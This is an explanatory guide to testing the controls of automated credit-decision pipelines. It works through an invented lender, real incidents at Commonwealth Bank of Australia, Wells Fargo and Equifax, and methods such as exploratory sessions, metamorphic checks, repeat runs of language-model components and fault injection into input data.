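# Testing the controls of automated credit-decision systems under stress and failure

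## How an automated credit decision is made and where its controls sit

An automated credit decision is a decision on a loan application that software makes alone or prepares for a person to confirm. The software combines what the applicant has declared with records from outside sources, estimates the risk that the loan will go unpaid, and then approves the application, declines it or passes it to a member of staff. Full automation is most common for small loans to individuals. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops in 2025 with 13 of them, ten of which used artificial intelligence for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), models at these banks supported human decisions, except on small retail loans, some of which the software decided alone. The ECB relied on the banks' own descriptions and did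 not present the result as a supervisory assessment.

The decision pipeline covers every step from application to outcome, including data sources, checks, the model, policy rules, human review and the notice to the applicant. A control is any step meant to prevent, detect or correct a wrong decision. A decision is wrong if the lender's own policy, applied to the true facts and a sound estimate of risk, would have produced a different one. A default does not by itself make the decision to lend wrong, because the lender may have priced and accepted that risk.

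### One application from form to notice

This and all later worked examples use an invented lender. It receives 20,000 applications a month for personal loans, and the average loan is 8,000 euros. Its model estimates each applicant's probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to repay within twelve months. The pipeline automatically approves applications with a PD below 8%, refers those from 8% to 14% to a human reviewer, and declines those above 14%. In a normal month, it approves 12,000 applications automatically, refers 3,000 and declines 5,000. If every approved applicant borrows, one month's automatic approvals come to 96 million euros of new loans. The lender expects 4% of these loans to default within twelve months, which is 480 loans with an original value of 3.84 million euros.

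Suppose an applicant asks for 8,000 euros and declares take-home pay of 2,500 euros a month and rent of 900. An identity check compares the applicant's name, birth date and identity document with outside records to check that the person exists and is the one applying. The pipeline then queries a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of debts and repayments. The bureau reports a car loan with a monthly instalment of 250 euros and no missed payments. With the applicant's permission, the pipeline also reads recent bank-account transactions, which show the salary as declared.

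Few of these raw facts go into the model as they stand. Software first turns them into derived variables, such as the share of income that goes to debt. The new loan would cost 250 euros a month, so this applicant's share is 500 out of 2,500, or 20%. The model combines such variables into a score, a number that ranks applicants by risk, and a formula converts the score into a PD. In logistic regression, a long-established type of credit model, the software multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the products to a fixed constant to get a total *z*, and computes

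PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A cutoff is the PD or score at which the outcome changes. The invented lender's cutoffs of 8% and 14% correspond to *z* = −2.44 and *z* = −1.82, so an input error that lowers *z* by about 0.63 is enough to move an applicant from the decline cutoff to the automatic-approval cutoff. Many banks now use other methods. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that the banks in the ECB workshops mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through successive yes-or-no splits. Cutoffs work the same way with these models. None of those banks let a model keep learning after deployment. If a model is frozen in this way and the approval rate jumps overnight, a tester knows that the cause lies in the applicants, the data, the rules or the surrounding code.

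The applicant's PD is 6%, low enough for automatic approval if the application also passes the policy rules. These are fixed conditions separate from the model, such as a minimum age or a debt limit. They cover what the PD leaves out, since a person may be likely to repay but only by going without necessities. One rule at the invented lender requires at least 800 euros a month to remain after housing and debt payments. This applicant has 1,100 euros left, so the pipeline approves the loan. (The monthly counts above are outcomes after the rules have been applied.) If the PD had been 10%, the application would have become a referral, a case that a human reviewer decides. A reviewer's decision that differs from what the model and rules recommend is called an override.

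The lender then notifies the applicant of the outcome, with reasons if it has declined the application. It keeps recording repayments and compares predicted with actual defaults, which takes twelve months because the PD covers that period. To detect problems sooner, the lender also monitors for drift, which is a change in the applicants, or in how their data relate to default, that makes the model less accurate.

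### Language models and agents inside the pipeline

The model in this example is predictive, meaning that it turns data into an estimate. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a commentary for lawyers, distinguishes predictive models from the newer generative systems, which summarise documents and draft text, and agentic systems, which carry out a sequence of tasks across several programs with little human intervention. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists other uses for it in lending: extracting figures from tax forms, bank statements and payslips, searching for missing information, and drafting credit memoranda.

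TD, a Canadian bank, has combined several of these tasks in one agent for mortgage applications. The agent gathers missing documents and verifies data, according to Crosman (2026), *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. It also calculates the client's income, compares figures with selected policy requirements and writes a summary for the human underwriter, according to Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending*. Deutsche Bank's technology chief claims that AI has shortened some lending decisions for smaller companies from weeks to minutes (Reuters, *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*). Reading and scoring may not remain separate tasks. *LendNova* (2026) describes a research system in which a language model assesses credit risk directly from the raw text of bureau records.

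When an agent calculates an applicant's income, its mistakes carry through to the PD. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 188 mortgage cases. Each case posed a question of the kind loan officers ask, to be answered from a synthetic bank statement and, for about half the questions, the applicant's financial profile. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly included items. For controls, the distribution of errors matters more than the total. The benchmark has two sets of documents for each question, with the same intended answer. When Gemini failed on one set, it was 10.7 times as likely to fail on the other as when it had succeeded on the first. Its errors were mostly systematic, so a lender that has the same model read every statement twice and compares the answers would probably miss most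 of them. A useful check needs a different source, such as the employer's payroll record.

Language models can also serve as controls. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype built at Erste Bank in Austria that extracts rules from the bank's lending policy and checks corporate loan files against them. On 11 real files, the prototype correctly marked 11 of 13 known policy exceptions and found others that manual reviewers had overlooked. It also tended to flag too much, but the rate of false alarms is unknown because Voboril reviewed only selected findings with an expert. The sample was also small.

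Tools of this sort can become part of the decision without anyone approving the change. Legal 500 describes a hypothetical bank that buys software to transcribe company accounts into a standard form. The software starts flagging breaches of loan conditions, then drafting the credit memorandum, and eventually risk ratings change with its output. Yet nobody has added it to the list of models that the bank validates. A tester who maps the pipeline from that list will miss the software. It is better to trace a few real applications through every program that handled them.

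### Where each control acts

A preventive control acts before a decision takes effect. A detective control reports a fault that is already present, and a corrective control stops the damage or repairs it. The typical places are these:

| Stage | Example of a fault | Control | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Income typed with an extra zero | Range and format checks | Prevents |
| Identity | Stolen or made-up identity | Match with documents and outside records | Prevents |
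| Bureau and account data | Source returns blanks or old records | Completeness and date checks | Prevents if it blocks the case, detects if it only logs it |
| Derived variables | Wrong formula or unit | Separate recalculation of a sample | Detects |
| Model | PD no longer fits the applicants | Drift monitors | Detects |
| Cutoffs and policy rules | Wrong value after an update | Second approval, trial on past applications | Prevents |
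| Referral | Borderline or contradictory case | Human review, with power to override | Prevents |
| Notice | Decline based on a false record | Stated reasons and a complaints route | Detects, and can correct the single case |
| After the decision | Fault spread over many cases | Re-performance: independent recomputation of past decisions | Detects |
| Whole pipeline | Confirmed fault | Emergency stop, and a fallback (a reduced way of deciding) | Corrects, by ending further harm |
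| Existing loans | Customers already affected | New decision, write-off or compensation | Corrects |

A control's name is a poor guide to its function. Some banks in the ECB workshops used "human in the loop" for someone who only explains the decision to customers who ask, and who therefore comes in too late to prevent it. Few of the banks reported having explicit fallback procedures for an AI failure, so their corrective controls appear limited.

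A lender needs an internal detective control for faults that loosen lending, because complaints are unlikely to reveal them. Unlike applicants who are wrongly declined, those who wrongly receive a loan usually have no motive to read the reasons and object.

Controls on rule changes may soon have less time to work. In a 12-week pilot at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, staff turned 14 credit policy standards into automated decision flows and tested changes on about 2,700 past applications. The time for a rule change fell from six months to 24 hours, according to Business News This Week's *ABN AMRO Partners With Taktile on AI Credit Policies*, a joint press release by the bank and its software supplier. The bank says any real change would still go through its normal approval. Testing a change on past applications is a good preventive control against a mistyped limit, but it is weaker evidence on whether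 a looser rule is safe, since a lender has no repayment record for the applicants it turned away.

### When a control holds

A control holds if and only if it detects the fault, triggers the right action, and does so before the harm exceeds a stated limit. Voboril's prototype missed two exceptions, one of them because it took the wrong action. The language model correctly identified that the exception applied, but marked the rule as compliant because the loan file already mentioned the exception. Too many alerts can also stop people from taking the right action. Legal 500 warns that managers come to treat serious warnings as background noise when thresholds are badly tuned and there are more alerts than staff can review.

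The time condition can be put as simple arithmetic. Let *h* be the harm that a fault causes per day, *D* the detection delay (the time from the start of the fault to the control's report) and *R* the time from the report until the action takes effect. With a steady fault, the control meets its limit *L* if

h × (D + R) ≤ L.

Suppose a fault makes 20 of the invented lender's roughly 400 daily automatic approvals wrong, so that it lends 160,000 euros a day against policy. If the lender has set its limit for such lending at 1.6 million euros, it has ten days to detect the fault and stop it. A daily check that reports the fault after two days, followed by a stop one day later, lets through 480,000 euros, which is within the limit. The same check run monthly may not report the fault for 30 days, by which time the lender has lent 4.8 million euros against policy and exceeded the limit, even if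 the check's logic is sound.

The lender has to set *L* before the test, or almost any result can be called tolerable afterwards. *L* also needs a unit that the lender can count immediately. Defaults take too long to appear, so wrong approvals or euros wrongly lent are better units. People wrongly refused need a separate limit.

### An accurate model in a failing pipeline

In July 2011 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an automated system to assess personal overdraft applications. A programming error in its serviceability calculator, which works out whether a customer can afford the debt, replaced some customers' declared housing costs with zero and their living costs with a benchmark that was sometimes far too low. The error lasted until September 2015. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission's notice *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016)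 reports that the bank approved 9,577 customers it would otherwise have declined and gave 1,152 others too high a limit. Some had declared expenses above their income. The bank found the error in an internal review and reported it after surveillance by the regulator.

Australian Associated Press' *CBA took 4 years to discover program error* reports that a bank executive later told a public inquiry there had been "a number of controls in place" that would normally catch such errors. The bank fixed the fault within 17 days of detecting it, so nearly all the harm came from the delay in detection. The wrong approvals averaged about 190 a month. If they occurred at an even pace, a control that reported the error on the first day would have limited them to roughly 110 instead of 9,577.

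A better default model would not have put the missing rent back into the calculator. If the invented applicant with a PD of 6% pays 1,400 euros in rent, only 600 euros remain each month, and the policy rule should decline the loan. If the software reads the rent as zero, 2,000 euros appear to remain and the loan is approved. The PD is 6% in both cases because this model does not use rent. A validator who examined only the model would find nothing wrong, and might have no mandate to look further, because OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the US supervisor of national banks, excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules from its definition of a model.

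The public accounts do not explain why ordinary monitoring did not expose the Australian error sooner, but two features would have made it hard to see. The fault seems to have been present from the system's launch, so comparing later months with the first ones would have shown no change. It also affected only about 2% of the bank's personal overdraft customers, by the bank's own estimate.

At the invented lender, a fault affecting 2% of automatic approvals would be hard to detect from defaults. Suppose that 240 of its 12,000 automatic approvals each month go to people whom the affordability rule should have stopped, and that 12% of them default instead of 4%. Expected defaults rise from 480 to 499, and the default rate from 4% to 4.16%. If borrowers default independently, the monthly figure has a standard deviation of about 21 defaults, which is more than the fault adds. The model's measured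 performance also hardly changes, because the model was built on borrowers who had passed the affordability rule and remains accurate for them. The first month's loans take a year to show their results, and in that year the lender makes 2,880 loans that the rule should have stopped, worth 23 million euros.

Comparing the rent on the form with the rent used in the calculation would expose the fault on the first affected file. Such checks depend on careful data management, the area where the findings of the ECB workshops were least reassuring. Singh and colleagues write that only a few of the banks reported applying data management standards effectively in practice.

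## Planning and running an exploratory investigation

A simple check would have exposed the fault at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but the check was hard to think of beforehand. Exploratory testing is a way to look for faults that nobody has listed in advance. The tester works within a written aim and a time limit, and uses each result to decide what to try next. In scripted testing, the tester writes down the inputs and expected results first, then runs the tests and compares the results with those expected.

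Testers can also combine scripted and exploratory testing. In *Exploratory Testing* (2017), a study of test processes at four Swedish companies, experienced testers rewrote an existing test case at several levels of exploration. Practitioners in *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017) favoured the more exploratory levels for finding unknown defects. Both studies also covered how easily testers could reproduce a defect, which matters to a lender that has to prove a fault to a supplier or a supervisor.

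### How much exploration finds

*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) compared exploratory testing with testing from pre-written test cases, using 46 students and 24 practitioners. All tested the same text editor, which had 25 planted faults in addition to its existing ones. Half received a short charter and started testing, while the other half wrote test cases and then ran them. Both groups had 90 minutes in total, the same user guide and the same instructions on test techniques.

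The exploratory group reported 292 genuine defects (8.3 per person) and the scripted group reported 64 (1.8 per person). The gap was widest for failures that appear only when three or more inputs combine, of which the exploratory group found 30 and the scripted group 2. The groups did not differ significantly in false reports. The exploratory testers also kept records, writing about 40 lines each on average, compared with about 50 for the scripted testers.

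These totals count a fault ten times if ten testers found it. The scripted group also spent part of its 90 minutes writing test cases. In an earlier experiment with the same editor, testers prepared their cases outside the timed sessions, and the difference in defects found was not statistically significant. Much of the exploratory group's advantage may therefore have come from skipping that preparation. A text editor is also easy to test, because almost anyone can tell when it goes wrong. Afzal and colleagues expect exploration to take more work in large and complex applications, where the correct behaviour is harder to establish, although writing test cases would take more work there too. For a lender, the experiment supports exploring first when time is short and the faults are unknown, but scripts remain the better way to check that an old fault has not come back.

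### From a map to a ranked list

The tester first maps the pipeline by following a handful of real applications through every program. These include an approval, a referral, a decline and something unusual, such as a joint application. At each hand-over, the tester notes which values are passed, what the receiving program does when a value is missing, who can change the program, and which control checks the result. The places where no control checks the result are the most interesting part of the map.

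The tester then turns the map into failure hypotheses. A usable hypothesis names the cause of a failure, where it occurs, the wrong decision that would follow and why existing controls might miss it. "The income data may be unreliable" is too vague to test. A tester can check a more specific hypothesis in an afternoon, such as: "The software that reads payslips mistakes gross pay for take-home pay, so the affordability rule passes people it should stop, and nobody compares the two figures."

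Testers will have more hypotheses than they have time to test, so they rank them by harm and by how long the fault could go unnoticed. A rough measure is the number of wrong decisions per day multiplied by the detection delay in days. The table shows this measure for the invented lender, which now also uses a language model to read payslips. All figures are invented.

| Failure hypothesis | Wrong approvals per day | Days until a report | Wrong approvals by then |
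|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of applicants in shared households reaches the calculator as zero | 8 | 360 (yearly file review) | 2,880 |
| Language model takes gross pay for take-home pay | 15 | 30 (monthly sample) | 450 |
| Bureau sends a blank and the software reads it as "no debts" | 60 | 7 (weekly completeness report) | 420 |
| Someone types the approval cutoff as 18% instead of 8% | 150 | 1 (daily approval count) | 150 |

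The mistyped cutoff ranks last even though it does the most damage per day, because the lender would notice it the next morning. These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, which is too rough to rank the two middle rows against each other, but the first row is clearly ahead. The measure also leaves out how likely each fault is. A tester can add a guess at the likelihood, but a fault that has stayed hidden for years will look unlikely to everyone who works with the system. Hypotheses about wrong refusals need their own list, since the lender cannot trade wrong refusals off against euros wrongly lent.

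### One charter and one session

A charter is a short written brief for one session. The one that Afzal and colleagues gave their exploratory group covered what to test, why, how, and which problems to look for, and it told testers to try exceptional cases and things a user could do wrong. A charter for a lender also has to fix the test setting and the conditions for stopping. This one is for the top hypothesis at the invented lender:

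| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether the affordability rule uses the declared rent for every type of household |
| Reason | Possibly 2,880 wrong approvals before the yearly file review |
| Area | Application form, remaining-income calculation, affordability rule; not the default model |
| Setting | Copy environment, stored bureau answers, outgoing messages switched off |
| Access | Form, outcome, and the rent value inside the calculator |
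| Starting case | Take-home pay 2,500 euros, rent 900, car loan 250, new instalment 250, so 1,100 remain |
| First steps | Raise the rent up to the rule's limit and one euro past it; repeat for each household type; vary the order of entry |
| Signs of a fault | Form and calculator show different rents; the outcome stays the same past the limit |
| Time | 90 minutes, one tester and one note-taker |
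| Stop at once if | A test application reaches a bureau, a customer or the payment system |

The rule requires 800 euros to remain. With a rent of 1,200 euros, exactly 800 remain and the pipeline approves the loan. With a rent of 1,201 euros, it declines, as it should. The tester then changes the household type from "tenant" to "shared household" and leaves the rent at 1,201 euros. This time the pipeline approves the loan, and the calculator shows a rent of zero.

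An exploratory tester who finds this failure asks what else could have the same cause, whereas a scripted test would record it and move on to the next case. The tester switches back to "tenant", which should restore the decline. The form shows 1,201 euros again, but the loan is still approved. The form evidently clears the stored rent when the applicant selects "shared household" and does not save it again when the applicant switches back. The fault therefore also affects tenants who clicked the wrong option and corrected themselves, a group that the original hypothesis did not include. If the investigation points to something outside the charter, such as a similar field for child maintenance, the tester writes it down as the aim of another session.

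For each step, the log should record the time, the value changed, the expected and actual results, and the reason for the next step. It should also record the software, model and rule versions, because without them nobody can repeat the session after an update. Session-based test management, an approach from 2000 that Afzal and colleagues drew on, adds a debriefing in which the test lead reviews the session report and gives feedback. A lender should also use the debriefing to decide whether a finding justifies stopping part of the pipeline.

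Finally, the tester reduces each finding to the smallest case that still shows it. Two short scripts suffice here: a shared household with a rent of 1,201 euros, and a tenant who has switched type and back. The system must decline both. The lender runs the scripts after every change to the form, the calculator or the rules. Ahmed (2026), in *CTML*, describes a suitable arrangement: a central registry of versioned test definitions, a program that runs the tests whenever someone changes the code, and a store that keeps every past result. He tried it on synthetic data from industrial equipment, so it is a model for organising tests, not evidence about credit systems.

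### Judging a decision when nobody knows the right one

In the rent example, the policy rule fixes the correct outcome, but there is no equivalent answer for a PD. Nobody can say whether a particular applicant's true risk is 7% or 9%, even though the lender's cutoff of 8% lies between them. Software testers call the source of the expected result a test oracle. *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* notes that testers often recognise a critical defect only if they know the expected behaviour.

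One way around the problem is metamorphic testing, which compares outputs with each other. The tester changes a credit application in a known way and checks a relation between the two outputs that must hold whatever the right decision is. Three such relations suit almost any credit pipeline.

*Submitting the same application twice should give the same decision.* The tester has to freeze the bureau and account data and reset the system between runs. Without the reset, a check for duplicate applications may correctly stop the second one.

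*Higher verified income alone should never turn an approval into a decline.* The test changes only the verified income and lets the software recalculate ratios such as debt to income. A referral can be legitimate, for example when the new income is implausible for the stated job, but a decline is not. Models built from decision trees can break this rule because a few high earners who happened to default can raise the predicted probability of default for everyone in their income band. The lender can run the check on thousands of past applications by adding 10% to each verified income and counting the approvals that turn into declines.

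*Changing an irrelevant detail should not change the system's output.* Examples are the format of a phone number or the order in which the applicant uploads documents. The lender has to decide before testing which details are irrelevant, or every violation will lead to an argument about whether the detail matters.

All three would hold even if the software ignored rent altogether, so a tester also needs relations in which the outcome must change. For example, raising the rent far enough must turn an approval into a decline. All of these relations could still hold if an error shifted every case in the same direction, such as by halving every PD. To find such an error, the tester has to recompute the PD independently or compare predictions with actual defaults.

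### Repeat runs for language models

A language model can give different answers to the same input because the software that runs it usually picks each word partly at random. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how the pipeline treats an application. The tester sends the same application, with its data unchanged, through the pipeline several times and reports how often the decision changes. These runs use the lender's production model version and settings, because results obtained with less randomness would not describe the system the lender operates.

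Suppose the invented lender picks 200 applications at random and runs each ten times. For 188 of them, all ten decisions agree. Of the other 12, seven split nine to one, three split eight to two and two split five to five. Counting the minority decisions, and half the runs in each even split, gives only 23 of the 2,000 runs, or about 1.2%. But 6% of the applications received more than one decision. At 20,000 applications a month, the outcome would depend partly on chance for about 1,200 people, which readers couldn't tell from the 1.2% alone.

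If an application has probability *p* of being approved in each run, two independent runs will differ on approval with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. Ten runs will miss many rare flips, so the 6% is probably too low. For example, an application that flips once in 50 runs on average has only an 18% chance of flipping in ten.

The tester should record the extracted values as well as the decision, because a one-euro variation in a payslip reading won't matter for most applicants but can change the decision for someone at the limit of the affordability rule. A model whose errors are mostly systematic, like the best one in the mortgage benchmark by Toles and colleagues, can give the same wrong answers on every run and so pass a repeat-run test perfectly.

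### Where to test, and with how much access

A tester can work in four settings, which trade realism against risk to applicants:

| Setting | What happens | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Recorded applications run through the software again | Effect of a change, broken relations, wrong past decisions | Live connections; faults already present in the recorded inputs |
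| Copy environment | Invented applications run through a separate installation | Rare combinations, missing data, outages, the emergency stop | Differences between the copy and the real system |
| Parallel run without effect | Real applications also go through a second pipeline whose decisions nobody uses | Current data, real volumes, disagreements with the live pipeline | Reactions of applicants and reviewers |
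| Live trial | The tested version decides a small share of real applications | The whole chain, including people | Little, but mistakes affect real people |

Replaying an application can miss an error that occurred before the data was saved. If the form reset the applicant's rent to zero before the lender saved it, the replay will also use zero and reproduce the wrong approval. The matching results can then be mistaken for proof that the approval was correct. A replay should therefore start from the earliest record available, preferably what the applicant typed.

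Most exploratory sessions belong in the copy environment, where the tester can try anything, including deliberately corrupting data. A parallel run is a sensible next step for a new model or rule. The lender needs a live trial, with a strict limit on the amount lent, to learn whether applicants whom only the new version approves repay their loans.

Access matters as much as the setting. With full access to code, configuration, logs and intermediate values, the tester can compare the rent at each hand-over and locate the fault. With partial access, the tester can submit applications and see the outcomes but nothing in between. The tester can still use the relations and repeat runs, which need only inputs and outputs, to show that something is wrong, but not where.

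With vendor-only access, the supplier runs the component and conducts any tests. The lender can still write the test cases, keep the expected results to itself and ask for the output of every case instead of an overall pass rate. It can also log everything it exchanges with the supplier in normal business, and search those logs for nearly identical applications that received different results. This is much weaker than testing directly, and a lender that wants more should negotiate the right to test before it signs the contract.

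### Protecting applicants and bureau files

In every setting, an investigation must harm no real applicant and leave no test record in a credit bureau's files. A lender's query can leave a record that other lenders see, and several recent applications can count against a person. A tester who sends a colleague's details through the live connection 40 times may reduce the colleague's chance of getting a mortgage.

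The copy environment should therefore answer bureau queries from stored responses. If a test needs the real connection, the lender should first agree on test identities with the bureau, because an invented name and birth date may match a living person. The lender should also block letters, emails, payments and reports of new loans, and mark every test record to keep it out of the data used for monitoring or for building the next model.

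Before the session, the tester submits one harmless application and checks that nothing leaves the environment. Afterwards, the tester compares the list of test applications with the bureau's record of queries and the lender's record of outgoing messages. Any unexpected match is an incident, and the lender has to correct it at the bureau as well as in its own system. In a live trial, a person checks each adverse decision before the notice goes out, and nobody plants faults. If a replay shows that the lender wrongly refused a real person, the tester passes the case on for a new decision.

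### Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification tool

The US bank Wells Fargo used a software tool to assess whether struggling borrowers qualified for a mortgage modification, a change in loan terms meant to help them keep up payments. The calculation included attorneys' fees for the foreclosure. According to Wells Fargo's *Form 10-K* (2019), an error overstated these fees for certain accounts in foreclosure between 13 April 2010 and 2 October 2015, when the bank corrected it. A wider review later found related errors in the maximum fees allowable for certain accounts. These errors affected foreclosures between 15 March 2010 and 30 April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls.

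In August 2018 the bank disclosed that it had failed to grant modifications to about 625 customers who qualified and had foreclosed on about 400 of them (Fortune, *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes*, 2018). After the wider review, the bank raised the figures to 870 customers wrongly denied a modification or repayment plan and about 545 foreclosures (DS News). The bank maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures (IEEE Spectrum, *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans*, 2018). Some of these borrowers might have lost their homes even with a modification.

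The 870 wrong refusals over eight years average about nine a month, which a monitor of overall approval rates could easily miss. Tests that compare outputs with each other would probably have missed the error too, because a tool that consistently overstates a fee still gives the same answer when the same application is submitted twice, and a higher income still never hurts the borrower.

Comparing the fee inside the tool with the fee on the borrower's account is the test most likely to expose the first error. Wells Fargo stated that customers were not charged the incorrect fees, so the two figures should have differed. The comparison would also have caught the error in files where the overstatement was too small to change the outcome, and there may have been many more of those than the 870. To find the errors in the maximum fees, a tester would check each limit in the tool against the relevant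 programme's rules, such as those of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and then enter a fee just above the limit to see whether the tool reduces it to that limit.

The related errors persisted for more than two and a half years after the bank corrected the first error in October 2015. The filing does not explain what led to that correction or what else the bank examined at the time. The obvious next step in an exploratory session that started from the first error would have been to check every other fee value the tool used.

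## Testing what happens when input data are wrong or missing

The errors at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Wells Fargo arose in the lenders' own software. Data can also be wrong when they reach the lender, and then even faultless software produces wrong decisions. To find out whether the controls detect such errors, testers use fault injection, which means deliberately putting a known error into a system. Unlike in exploratory testing, the testers know beforehand that there is a fault to find, so a control that should have reported it and didn't has failed the test.

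The tester runs the same batch of applications twice in the copy environment, once clean and once with the fault. The difference between the two sets of decisions is the harm caused by the fault. The clean run also shows which alerts would have appeared anyway, and those don't count as detecting the fault.

### Seven faults to inject

| Fault | How to inject it | How it shows | Control that should react | Evidence that it did |
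|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Delete the verified income | Blank field, until a program fills it | Completeness check before any filling | Log gives time and count; cases wait or go to a reviewer |
| Silent default | Turn an unanswered bureau query into "no debts" | Valid value that appears too often | Count of identical values; separate codes for "none" and "unknown" | Alert names the field and the value |
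| Stale bureau file | Return a file from six months ago | Recent debts absent | Freshness check on the file's own date | Application stops and a new query appears in the log |
| Changed unit or code | Send yearly income as monthly, or swap two status codes | Values twelve times too high, or category shares that jump | Range check; comparison with the previous day | Feed stops at the first affected batch |
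| Duplicate | Enter one debt twice | Instalments too high | Search for matching debts | Log lists both records and the one it set aside |
| Wrong person | Attach the file of another invented person with the same name | Plausible file, but the address history does not fit | Match on several identifiers | Referral that lists the conflicting fields |
| Late feed | Hold back account data for two days | Old values in new decisions | Check on arrival time | Alert precedes the first decision that would use old data |

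Testers need evidence that the control itself caught the error, because a pipeline can reject a faulty application for an unrelated reason. If a tester attaches another person's file and the pipeline declines the loan, it may have done so because that person had too much debt.

The tester can also vary the size of the fault, corrupting 1% of the batch, then 2%, then 5%, and note the smallest share that a control reports. This is more useful than a single test at 50%, which almost any control would pass.

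Real faults are often messier than injected ones. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) describes a fault at Equifax, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, which accepted the order without admitting the findings. A coding error in March 2022 duplicated certain disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, and found 10,000 more in the process. A test should therefore continue after the alarm and check that the wrong records are removed.

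The order also describes a weak matching rule. After Equifax deleted a disputed debt, its software generally blocked the debt from returning only if certain fields matched exactly or almost exactly. If the original lender sold the debt to a collector, the same debt could reappear under the collector's name. A tester who injects only exact copies would miss this flaw, so the test also needs a copy with a different creditor or account number.

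### What the usual checks miss

A format check tests whether a value has the right form, such as a number in the income field or a permitted code in the employment field. It does not catch an incorrect rent of zero, because zero is a number. It also misses the error if a supplier swaps the codes for "employed" and "retired", because both codes are still permitted.

A range check blocks values outside set limits. Suppose a lender accepts monthly incomes of up to 20,000 euros, and a supplier starts sending yearly figures instead. The check blocks an applicant who earns 2,500 euros a month, because the income is recorded as 30,000, but passes one who earns 1,500, recorded as 18,000. It therefore misses the error for low earners, for whom it matters most. A lower limit would catch more of these errors but would also block genuine high earners. Comparing the day's median income with the previous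 day's works better, since the median would jump twelvefold.

A freshness check compares the date of a record with the date of the decision. It should use the date on which the bureau compiled the file rather than the delivery date, because a program may resend a six-month-old file with today's delivery date. Even a file compiled this morning may lack a loan that the applicant took out last week, because the other lender has not reported it yet.

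A consistency check compares fields that should agree, such as the declared salary and the salary in the bank transactions. It is the most powerful of the four checks, but it fails when both fields come from the same source. If a language model misreads a payslip, for example, the income and the debt ratio calculated from it will agree even though both are wrong. People who falsify documents also make the fields agree, so catching them requires different tests. The check's rules may be incomplete too. Equifax relied on automated rules to catch illogical answers from lenders about disputed debts, but the CFPB found that the rules missed some.

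### An income feed that fails for 8% of applications

In this invented example, a lender obtains verified incomes through a feed that normally fails for 1% of applications. One month it fails for 8%, or 1,600 applications, and the software fills each gap with the median income of past applicants. The alarm is set at 10% missing, so it does not go off, even though the fault breaches the lender's limit.

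The pipeline automatically approves 78% of these 1,600 applications (1,248) when it uses the median income, but would have approved 60% (960) with the true incomes. Approvals rise because many low earners now pass on income they don't have, while most high earners pass either way. The 288 extra approvals are a net figure, so if 40 high earners lost their approval, 328 other applicants wrongly gained one.

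The 288 loans come to 2.3 million euros. If 15% of them default and the lender loses 70% of the loan each time (the loss given default), the loss is

288 × 8,000 × 0.15 × 0.70 ≈ 242,000 euros.

The lender's limit for lending against policy is 1.6 million euros, so it has exceeded the limit without any control reporting it. The approval rate barely shows the problem. It rises from 60% to 61.4% for the month, and the increase on a single day is about ten approvals on top of 400, which is less than the standard deviation of about 13 from chance alone.

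### Where to set the alarm

An alarm at 10% may sound cautious, but nobody derived the number from the harm. The lender receives about 667 applications a day. If the software fills in the income for a share *a* of them, and this raises their approval rate by 18 percentage points, the lending against policy each day is

667 × *a* × 0.18 × 8,000 ≈ 960,000 × *a* euros.

| Alarm level | Lending against policy just below the alarm, per day | Days until the limit of 1.6 million euros |
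|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96,000 euros | 17 |
| 5% | 48,000 euros | 33 |
| 2.5% | 24,000 euros | 67 |

An alarm level is acceptable only if another control finds and stops faults too small to trigger it within the number of days in the last column. If the only other control is a monthly sample, a 10% alarm level is too high, and a 5% level leaves about three days to act.

False alarms limit how low the lender can set the alarm threshold. At the normal failure rate of 1%, about seven incomes a day are missing, with a standard deviation of 2.6 if failures are independent. An alarm set at 2.5%, or 17 a day, would then sound by chance less than once a year. But real failures cluster, because an outage at one bank affects all its customers at once, so the lender should test the threshold on its own past data before adopting it. When the feed fails for 8% of applications, about 53 incomes a day are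 missing, and an alarm set at 2.5% sounds on the first day.

The counter has to run before the program that fills in missing values, because afterwards none are missing. It should also count missing values separately for each source. If 8% of applicants use one bank and the connection to that bank fails completely, data are missing for only 8% of applicants overall but for 100% of that bank's applicants, which would trigger an alarm set at any sensible level.

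An even better pipeline would never approve a loan automatically on a guessed income. Referring all 1,600 applications would add 1,360 to the usual 3,000 referrals (240 would have gone to reviewers anyway), and reviewers might not be able to handle that many. The lender can reduce the number by computing each decision twice, once with a low income and once with a high one, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of past applicants' incomes. If the outcome is the same both times, the missing income probably doesn't matter, and only the remaining cases need a reviewer or a new query.

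### Why random errors make a weak test

The failures in this example affected applicants of every kind. Suppose instead that they affect only people with irregular pay, that the pipeline normally approves 40% of these people, and that substituting the median income raises this to 70%. With the same 8% of incomes missing, there are now 480 extra approvals instead of 288. A tester who deletes incomes at random will reproduce roughly the first case and underestimate the harm of the second by 40%.

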